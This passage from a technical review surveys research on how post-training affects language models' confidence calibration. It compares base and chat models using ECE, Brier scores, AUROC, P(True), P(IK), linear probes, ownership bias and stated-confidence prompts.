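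Some changes after post-training don't look like sharpening. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made Gemma 4 31B begin its solutions to grade-school math problems with different first tokens. The base model solved 70% of the problems when it started with its most likely token and 55% when it started with its 20th most likely. The chat model gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5%, but its success rate no longer fell in the same way when it started with less likely ones. This may just mean that the chat model can solve a problem however it begins. The first token of a worked solution is mostly a matter of wording, so its probability is weak evidence of the model's confidence in the final answer.

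Further training can even reverse the ranking. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) started from the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and trained it with reinforcement learning on math problems. They measured how concentrated its next-token probabilities were before it began a solution, and checked whether this predicted success. Average AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.320. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident on problems it then failed. The scores still carried information about success, since reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.68, but a uniform sharpening is unlikely to explain the reversal.

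### Accuracy gains distort the comparison

Post-training often raises accuracy, which changes ECE and the Brier score even if confidence stays the same. For a model with 90% confidence in every answer, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% lowers ECE by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20.

The Brier score's baseline depends on accuracy. A model with accuracy a that gives every answer confidence a scores a × (1 − a). Its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but its score still improves from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.16 at 80%. The table compares the Brier scores that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured on MMLU with this baseline, assuming the scores cover only each model's top answer. Each cell gives the model's score, then the baseline.

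| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.171 / 0.234 | 0.189 / 0.215 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.123 / 0.192 | 0.141 / 0.168 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.171 / 0.219 | 0.239 / 0.211 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.114 / 0.151 | 0.128 / 0.147 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.197 / 0.250 | 0.381 / 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.142 / 0.197 | 0.226 / 0.191 |

The Brier score got worse after post-training in every pair, while the baseline, the score for a single constant confidence, improved because accuracy rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by 0.018 when the gain in accuracy alone should have lowered it by 0.019. The confidences therefore deteriorated more than the change in raw scores suggests. All six base models scored better than their baselines, but the chat versions of Qwen3 4B and the two Gemma models scored worse than theirs.

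Their probabilities may still carry information. Calibration error adds at least the square of ECE to the Brier score. For the chat version of Qwen3 4B, which has an ECE of 0.240, that is at least 0.057. Removing the calibration error would leave a score of at most 0.182, well below the baseline of 0.211. The model's probabilities are badly miscalibrated, but they probably still separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

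Comparing AUROC avoids the problem of scale, but accuracy affects AUROC too. In the three-group example, suppose post-training raises the model's accuracy on the first group from 60% to 70%, and its confidence there from 0.6 to 0.7. The model is still perfectly calibrated, and its overall accuracy has risen from 73% to 77%. But its AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.62, because two groups that used to differ in difficulty are now equally hard.

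Researchers disagree about how to correct for this. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which can be compared directly with the model's performance on the task. Cacioli argues that meta-d′ is undefined for open-ended questions because it requires a task with two possible responses.

A cleaner solution is to hold the answers fixed. Tan and colleagues did this by scoring each chat model's answers with its base model, so accuracy is the same for both sets of confidences. They also used labeled answers to fit a temperature to the chat model's confidences. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's Brier score was 0.170 with the rescaled chat confidences and 0.172 with the base model's, so rescaling worked about as well as using the base model. On MMLU, the scores were 0.202 and 0.147. ECE was low for both, at 0.031 and 0.038, so most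 of this gap must come from how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the base model's advantage on MMLU may come from disagreement between the two models, rather than from a loss of information in the chat model. When the base model's top answer differs from the chat model's, it assigns the chat model's answer a low probability, and such disagreement is a sign of error.

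### Steering chat models with base-model directions

A chat model's internal activations may be a good guide to its accuracy even when its outputs are a poor one. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) suggest that overconfidence in chat models may be a "readout failure", meaning that the model still has the information but does not use it when stating its confidence.

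They worked with the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They asked the base models to rate their confidence that they could solve each problem, using 11 prompts that encouraged confidence levels from very low to very high. For each problem, they averaged the activations for replies above 75% confidence and subtracted the average for replies below 25%. They averaged these differences over many problems to get a "confidence direction", then added multiples of it to the chat models' activations while those models stated their confidence.

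The table gives average stated confidence when the researchers subtracted 0.75 times the direction, left the model alone, or added 0.75 times the direction:

| Chat model | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

The directions still work after post-training, but they control the level of confidence a model states, and the experiment did not test whether that level matches the model's accuracy. Changing the stated confidence does not show that a model is calibrated, because a program that printed random percentages could also be made to print higher or lower ones.

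Miao and Ungar trained two linear probes, simple predictors that read activations, on the Qwen2.5 base model. One estimated how often the model would solve a problem, and the other estimated the model's stated confidence. The first probe's estimates correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, but the two probes used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). A direction that controls stated confidence may therefore contain almost no information about accuracy, so finding that it is still present in a chat model does not show that the accuracy signal is too.

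Other experiments support the suggestion more directly. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from a chat model's final-layer activations to those of its base model, then calculated confidence from the mapped activations. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this gave a Brier score of 0.150, almost the same as the 0.147 from running the base model and far better than the 0.202 from temperature scaling. Once trained, the map needs only the chat model's activations, so those activations must still contain most of the information behind the base model's better score. This also makes it less likely that the base model's advantage came only from consulting a second model.

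Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a probe that separates true statements from false ones still works after post-training. They trained probes on the Llama 3.1 8B base model and applied them to its chat version. Across six sets of statements, accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than with probes trained on the chat model. The statements were simple and unambiguous, such as which country a city is in, and the models did not write them. The result is evidence that the base model's internal distinction between true and false statements survives post-training, but it does not show that a chat model can recognize its own mistakes on difficult questions.

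## P(True): asking a model to judge an answer

A researcher who cannot train a probe on a model's activations can show the model an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the reply "True" as the model's confidence. Most of what is known about this method comes from base models. Chat models do worse at it, partly because their confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer.

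### Base models judging their own answers

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on answers their base models wrote. They sampled an answer from the model's unaltered probabilities (a temperature of 1), then showed the model the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The tasks were TriviaQA, LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a story), arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval (writing short Python functions). The model had to judge a whole worked solution on GSM8K and a whole program on HumanEval.

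The 52-billion-parameter model tended to give right answers a higher P(True) than wrong ones. But the values were poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples from the task itself. They were typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost all were above 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong. The prompt did include six hand-written examples of such judgments, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the poor calibration.

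With 20 examples from the task in the prompt, P(True) became reasonably well calibrated, but the examples improved AUROC much less. One likely reason is that the examples show how often proposed answers on the task are right. A model that solves 30% of a set of problems can rank its solutions without that figure, but it needs the figure to give them calibrated probabilities. If this is the reason, P(True) will be calibrated on a new task only when the prompt includes labeled answers from that task.

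A model probably has more difficulty judging its own answers than judging exam options, because the wrong answers it samples are ones it already rates as plausible. In line with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third US president. The samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". The repeated "Jefferson" is a clue that Monroe is wrong. Seeing the samples improved results significantly on the short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, perhaps because two correct programs can look quite different.

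Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) only on base models. They warned that RLHF models would be less well calibrated and that some of their methods might work less well on such models.

A newer base model showed some ability to judge answers that are neither right nor wrong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, asked Qwen3 4B Base to answer open-ended requests and predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give its replies for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Given a few examples, it predicted the scores much better than random guessing would, though its predictions were noisy and often overconfident. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, since always predicting GPT-5.4's usual score would probably beat it too.

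### Base and chat models on the same options

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) for both versions of six models on MMLU. They did not ask the models to judge answers they had chosen. Instead, they presented each question four times, each time with a different option as the proposed answer, and scored all four probabilities. Three quarters of the proposed answers were therefore wrong. The table gives ECE:

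| Model | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 |

With the same plain prompt, every chat model was worse calibrated than its base model, and average ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.272. Post-training therefore worsens calibration when the model is asked about each answer separately, just as it worsens the calibration of letter probabilities. Using the chat template raised ECE in three models and lowered it in the other three.

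Gemma 3 4B went from the lowest ECE of the six to by far the highest. Exactly one option in four is right, so P(True) should average 25%. If the chat model was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 0.578 means that its P(True) averaged about 83%, so it judged nearly every option true, including options that contradict each other.

The base model's P(True) values were calibrated, with an ECE of 0.021, but they hardly separated right options from wrong ones. Their Brier score was 0.188, the same as from giving every option 25%. The model's letter probabilities on the same benchmark contained useful information, so it could compare four options better than it could judge one alone. Kadavath and colleagues' models had a similar weakness with "none of the above".

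Llama 3.1 70B lost much less. Its Brier score was 0.099 before post-training and 0.103 after. The rise in calibration error is large enough to account for the whole difference, so the chat version probably separated right options from wrong ones about as well as the base version.

### Chat models judging their own answers

Judging exam options is a substitute for the case that matters most in practice, where a chat model judges an answer it has just given. Tan and colleagues measured the calibration of these judgments for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The ECE of P(True) was between 0.21 and 0.25 on TriviaQA, and between 0.48 and 0.57 on SQuAD questions without their passages. P(True) had a lower ECE than the models' average token probabilities in only 7 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, so asking the model did not reliably improve calibration.

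For Qwen, the ECE and Brier score of P(True) were almost identical on all five datasets (0.567 and 0.565 on SQuAD, for example). When every probability is 0 or 1, both measures equal the share of wrong judgments, so Qwen's P(True) values were probably almost all close to 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues did not calculate P(True) for the base models, so we can't tell from their figures how much of this error came from post-training.

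Harder questions may affect the calibration of P(True) more than its ability to rank answers. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral 3 3B on three datasets. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 65%, but a ranking measure similar to AUROC stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 for P(True) and did not vary systematically with model size or difficulty. These modest values suggest that P(True) can still help sort answers on a task where the model is often wrong.

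### The same answer from the assistant or the user

The chat template marks whose turn an answer belongs to, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could test whether the turn affects the model's confidence. In one version of the prompt, the user asked the question, the proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked whether it was correct. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. Both versions included the same options.

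The chat models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn than in the user's message. The paper calls this "ownership bias". The table shows how much higher P(True) and its ECE were with the answer in the assistant's turn. The first four rows are averages over the six open models.

| Test | Difference in P(True) | Difference in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
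| GSM8K | 19.5 points | 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 points | 0.071 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 points | 0.063 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 points | 0.077 |

When the models stated their confidence as percentages or phrases, it shifted in the same direction. The size of the effect varied widely between models. On GSM8K, P(True) was 36 points higher for Qwen3 4B and 37 points higher for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 2 points higher for Gemma 3 27B.

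This result is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If sycophancy had dominated, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer in the assistant's turn as one they must have been confident about, since otherwise they would have given a different one. That inference was wrong in this experiment because the researchers had put the answers there.

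The two versions differed in more than the author of the answer. The assistant version had an extra turn and, at least in the prompts for stated confidence, used the wording "your answer" where the user version used "the answer". Three other experiments help separate the effects of these differences.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used answers that the models had chosen themselves. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 21 points and cut its rate of switching answers from 32.5% to 13.1%. The effect largely disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model, so just seeing an answer does not explain it.

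Gemma also overreacted to contradiction. When the prompt included another model's disagreement, Gemma's confidence fell about twice as far as Bayes' rule would justify. This happened even when Gemma's own answer was visible, and after accounting for the confidence boost from seeing it. Ownership bias and sycophancy can therefore exist in the same model. The model agrees less with an answer supplied by the user than with one in the assistant's turn, but a user's objection may still change its answer.

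*Who Flips?* (2026) varied only what models were told about authorship. Seven models read arguments against their answers, and in some runs the prompt added that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session. The added statement made every model change its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, although the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.5 points.

The cause may lie in the conversations used for instruction tuning. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open chat models the same errors, either in the user's message or in the assistant's turn. On average, the models reached the right answer 64.5% less often, in relative terms, when the error was in the assistant's turn. In several instruction-tuning datasets, the typical response contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples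 of corrected errors reduced the gap by 76%, which supports this explanation. Tsui measured corrections, not confidence. The paper also limits its conclusion to the role in the conversation, because the design could not separate the effect of authorship from that of the turn's position.

### Moving the answer into the user's message

A simple, training-free remedy for ownership bias is to copy the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, closing about half of the gap to the base models' average of 0.096.

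The benefit varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE fell from 0.113 to 0.022, slightly below its base model's. Qwen3 4B's barely changed, at 0.214 and 0.212. Gemma 3 4B's fell from 0.655 to 0.403 but was still far higher than its base model's.

It is also unclear whether the new prompt makes the models better judges or just less confident. When three quarters of the proposed answers are wrong and the models are overconfident, anything that lowers confidence for every answer will reduce ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would distinguish between these explanations. With the new prompt, only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B had better Brier scores than 0.188, the score for giving every answer a 25% probability of being correct.

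In ordinary use, a model's choice of an answer is evidence that the answer is correct. If a chat model is right 80% of the time, some extra confidence in its own answers is justified, and removing it could make the model underconfident. The lower ECE on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU without options is somewhat reassuring because those prompts contained a single answer instead of a list to choose from. But a developer would still need to test the change on answers the model actually gives on the intended task.

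Moving a model's answer into a user's message is also unlikely to expose most of its real mistakes. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made themselves, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Predicting success before answering

Unlike P(True), P(IK) uses only the question, without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and measured the share that were right. They added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict that share.

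They trained one 52-billion-parameter predictor on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python functions. The table compares the two predictors on each measure:

| Test | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
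| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were much less accurate, as measured by Brier score. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly every passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on all four tasks fixed this, but LAMBADA was then no longer a new task.

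GSM8K is the only test in the table that was new to both predictors. Wider training improved the ranking there, but it changed the predictor from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Raising the probabilities to correct the first predictor would therefore have made calibration worse if applied to the second.

Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They trained predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and compared them on questions that only one of the two models could answer. Each model's P(IK) was only about six points higher on the questions it alone could answer than on those only the other could answer, so general difficulty may account for much of the signal.

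They trained no chat model to predict P(IK). Later researchers have studied chat models with linear probes, which take less compute to train because the model's weights stay fixed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on TriviaQA questions for six models, most of them chat models. The probes' AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. A classifier given only the question text did better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but worse on the city questions for all six. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the model's own knowledge that carries over to new facts, though not to multi-step mathematics.

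*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found a similar limit in probes that judged answers a model had already worked out. The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, but not reliably from logic puzzles to mathematics.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B to predict from the question whether the model would succeed. The chat version's probe had a higher AUROC than the base version's, at 0.838 against 0.769 on MATH and 0.777 against 0.666 on GSM8K. Post-training had not removed the information about which problems the model would solve. The base model may have been harder to predict partly because it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as not finishing in the expected format.

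Those probes were tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, but only for post-trained models. For the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.727 on GSM8K, close to the 0.762 of a probe trained on GSM8K.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) has the closest comparison of transfer in base and chat models, though it uses statements that the models did not write. It trained probes to recognize true statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs or word definitions, then tested each probe on the other subjects. Probes trained on chat models generally transferred better than those trained on base models. Recognizing true statements differs from predicting one's own mistakes, so this is only weak evidence that P(IK) would transfer better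 in a chat model.

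## Confidence stated in numbers and words

Users who cannot see a model's probabilities can still ask it how confident it is. Tian and colleagues tried this on chat models in 2023 and found that the stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement among repeated answers. Later tests have been less favorable, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in which answers the models had to rate.

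### The prompts of 2023

The simplest prompt in the 2023 tests asked the model for its best guess and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess was to be right. Tian and colleagues varied it in three ways:

- Stages: in a one-stage prompt, the model gives its answer and the probability in the same reply. In a two-stage prompt, it answers first, and a second message asks for the probability.
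- Guesses: the model gives one, two or four guesses, each with a probability. Asked for the third US president, it might reply Jefferson 0.6, Adams 0.2, Madison 0.1 and Monroe 0.1. Its answer is then Jefferson, with 60% confidence.
- Numbers or phrases: the model can instead choose from a list of phrases that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted phrases to probabilities either with a survey of 123 people or with the model's own accuracy on other questions where it had used the same phrase.

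The table gives the ECE of GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions without answer options:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess, one stage | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, two stages | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, one stage | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, converted by survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
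| Phrase, converted by accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Asking for four guesses cut ECE by more than half on every dataset. Asking for one guess and then for its probability in a second message helped little, and was worse than sampling on SciQ. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not help.

Asking for four guesses instead of one mainly lowered confidence, probably because the alternatives took probability from the top guess. Fitting a temperature to the one-guess confidences reduced their ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, almost as good as the 0.065 from four guesses. The area under the curve of selective accuracy hardly changed on SciQ (0.744 with one guess, 0.763 with four), and on TruthfulQA it fell from 0.545 to 0.455. A prompt that lowers confidence improves the calibration of an overconfident model but would worsen that of an underconfident one.

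Using accuracy to convert confidence phrases to probabilities gave the lowest error on TruthfulQA, but it requires labeled answers from the same dataset. A developer with a new kind of question would have to collect labeled answers first.

Four guesses improved GPT-4's calibration about as much as GPT-3.5's, with ECE falling from 0.219 to 0.056 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA. They did not improve the calibration of the first version of Claude on TriviaQA (ECE of 0.074 and 0.075). For Llama 2 70B's chat version, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.069 on TriviaQA, from 0.266 to 0.105 on SciQ and from 0.405 to 0.231 on TruthfulQA. These reductions were proportionally smaller than GPT-3.5's on all three datasets.

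Llama's stated confidence was also worse than sampling at picking out its reliable answers on TriviaQA. The area under its selective accuracy curve fell from 0.865 with sampling to 0.816 with four guesses, whereas GPT-3.5's rose from 0.869 to 0.896. Some of Llama's decline may come from less accurate answers, because the area also depends on accuracy and the most common of ten samples is often more accurate than a single reply.

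Kim and Kang gave the one-guess prompt to five newer open chat models and did not replicate the advantage of stated confidence. Averaged over four datasets, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. Token confidence measured after the same prompt was better on both (0.308 and 0.757), but when measured after the question alone, it ranked answers worse than stated confidence did.

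### Rating every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Tian and colleagues. In the MMLU test where they measured P(True) for every option, they also asked for confidence in each option as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high". The models did not write freely. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to continue with each percentage from 0% to 100%, corrected for its general preference for short replies, and took the likeliest. Average ECE over the six models was:

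| Confidence measure | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Post-training raised the ECE of percentages and phrases in all six models. Percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) in every version of every model. Phrases were also worse calibrated than P(True), except in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, whose P(True) was exceptionally poorly calibrated.

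The chat models' confidences in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, because exactly one option is right. With the template and the answer in the assistant's turn, their total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. At 315%, the average confidence per option is 79%, although only 25% of the options are right.

These results are compatible with those of 2023. Suppose a chat model writes "90%" after every answer it rates. If it rates only its own answers and 80% of them are right, its ECE is 0.10. If it rates all four options of each question, 25% are right and its ECE is 0.65. Tian and colleagues ran the first kind of test, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the second.

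The two papers also made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared ways of measuring confidence within the same chat model, but did not measure its base model's percentages. A chat model's stated percentages can be better calibrated than agreement among its samples and still be worse than its base model's percentages. Tian and colleagues also tested P(True) on GPT-3.5, and it did worse than one-stage stated confidence on all three datasets. But OpenAI did not provide the probabilities, so they estimated P(True) from samples, which was cruder than the direct calculation Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used.

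Rating supplied answers may also be harder for models than rating their own. Kim and Kang inserted answers into their chat models' replies and had the models generate only the probability. The models gave a dataset's reference answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs they gave both answers the same confidence, and in 22% they gave the wrong answer more. They did give low confidence to obvious errors, averaging 18% for answers taken from other questions. Wording also affected confidence. On TriviaQA, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11.4 points more than another accepted form.

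### Base models' stated confidence

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and chat models rating only their chosen answers, and found more mixed results. It tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The study showed each model the option it had given the highest probability, presented as the selected answer, and asked for the probability that it was correct.

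Chat models stated higher confidence than their base models in all nine comparisons, yet they had the lower ECE in six. The results for Llama show how this happened:

| Test | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.330 |
| ARC-Easy | Chat | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.240 |
| CommonsenseQA | Chat | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 |
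| MMLU | Base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.166 |
| MMLU | Chat | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 |

The base model's average stated confidence stayed close to 48% and the chat model's close to 91%, whatever the accuracy. Which model had the lower ECE therefore depended mostly on which average was closer to the accuracy. The chat model's was closer on ARC-Easy, and the base model's was closer on MMLU. The chat model's lower ECE on ARC-Easy is thus weak evidence that it judged its answers better.

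This also helps explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the base models better. If 80% of a model's answers were right and it always wrote "50%", its ECE would be 0.30 when it rated only its own answers and 0.25 when it rated all four options for each question. Raising every stated confidence to "90%" would lower the first ECE to 0.10 but raise the second to 0.65.

Not every chat model was overconfident. Qwen's chat version stated an average confidence of only 39% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 82.5% of the time. The chat models' stated confidence was not better calibrated than their option probabilities in any of the nine comparisons, even though post-training had made the calibration of those probabilities worse every time.

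Base models were better calibrated than chat models in a larger comparison. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 base and chat models on eight classification tasks, including grammar, paraphrase and MMLU questions, and had them state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Average ECE was 0.191 for the base models and 0.287 for the chat models.

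However, the base models' prompts contained two solved examples with mid-scale confidence scores, such as 5 and 6, while the chat models' prompts contained an instruction with the score 2 as a format example. When Zhang and colleagues varied the example scores, very high scores pushed the replies towards 8 to 10, and two identical scores made the replies less varied. The examples may therefore have kept the base models from being overconfident, and a different pair could have changed the result of the comparison.

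Base models often ignore a request for a number, so Kim and Kang got few usable replies from some of them. Researchers can get a number for almost every question by restricting the output to numbers, scoring every possible percentage, or showing examples, but the number depends partly on the method. Even within Miao and Ungar's paper, the average confidence that Llama 3.1 8B's base model stated on MMLU without steering was 48.5% in one test and 18.7% in another.

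Miao and Ungar also found that solving the problem in the same reply changed how stated confidence related to accuracy in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B's base model. They compared the direction associated with high stated confidence to the one associated with high accuracy. The two were weakly aligned in later layers when the model only rated its confidence (cosine similarity up to 0.26), but pointed in opposing directions when it also solved the problem (as low as −0.63). Tian and colleagues had found better calibration when chat models gave the answer and probability together, but they compared this with rating an answer already given, while Miao and Ungar compared it with rating a problem the model had not answered.

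### Easy and hard domains

If a model's stated confidence stays about the same across subjects, it will be overconfident on hard subjects and may be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found it in 11 post-trained models. Across six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On SciQ and reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

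SciQ was easy in that test partly because the questions had answer options. Kim and Kang used SciQ without options, and under strict grading all five of their chat models were overconfident. Models can therefore look well or badly calibrated on a subject depending on the answer format. The law school puzzles test reasoning, not knowledge of law, so they are not evidence about calibration on legal questions.

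Michael and colleagues created a forecasting test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables. For each age in the range, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add the results. A guess is very likely to be within 20 years for a man who is already 80, but unlikely to be within one year for almost anyone.

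On the one-year questions, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. The table gives results over all the questions for the six models that the paper classes as chat models rather than reasoning models:

| Model | True probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Slope | Rounded replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 | 99.5% |
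| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 100% |

The slope is the number of points by which overconfidence grows when the best achievable probability falls by one point. A model that guesses well but always states the same confidence has a slope of 1, and one whose confidence falls in step with the probability has a slope of 0. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence barely changed with difficulty. GPT-4o had the lowest ECE of the six models, but its slope was three times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its average confidence was good, but it changed much less with difficulty than Gemini 2.5 Flash's did.

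Differences in calibration between medical subjects may also come largely from difficulty. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six closed models on 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were also most accurate on skin diseases and least accurate on social and preventive medicine, where they were systematically overconfident. With so few questions per specialty, part of the measured error is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% every time would have an ECE of about 0.024 on average.

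More accurate models were not always better calibrated, though. In Boie and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE (0.060) with 88.6% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 was more accurate (90.4%) but had an ECE of 0.094. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 0.127. On another set of medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that stated confidence had a worse Brier score than token probability for every model tested. The difference was small for GPT-4o (0.10 against 0.09).

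On the hardest questions, a model's stated confidence can give no indication of whether its answer is right. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on medical questions with images. On MedXpertQA, which requires several steps of clinical reasoning, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, even after training to improve it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six much stronger frontier models on an unusual task, attributing answers to authors by age. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. The models differed consistently in average confidence, so a stated percentage was a better guide to which model had written it than to whether the answer was right.

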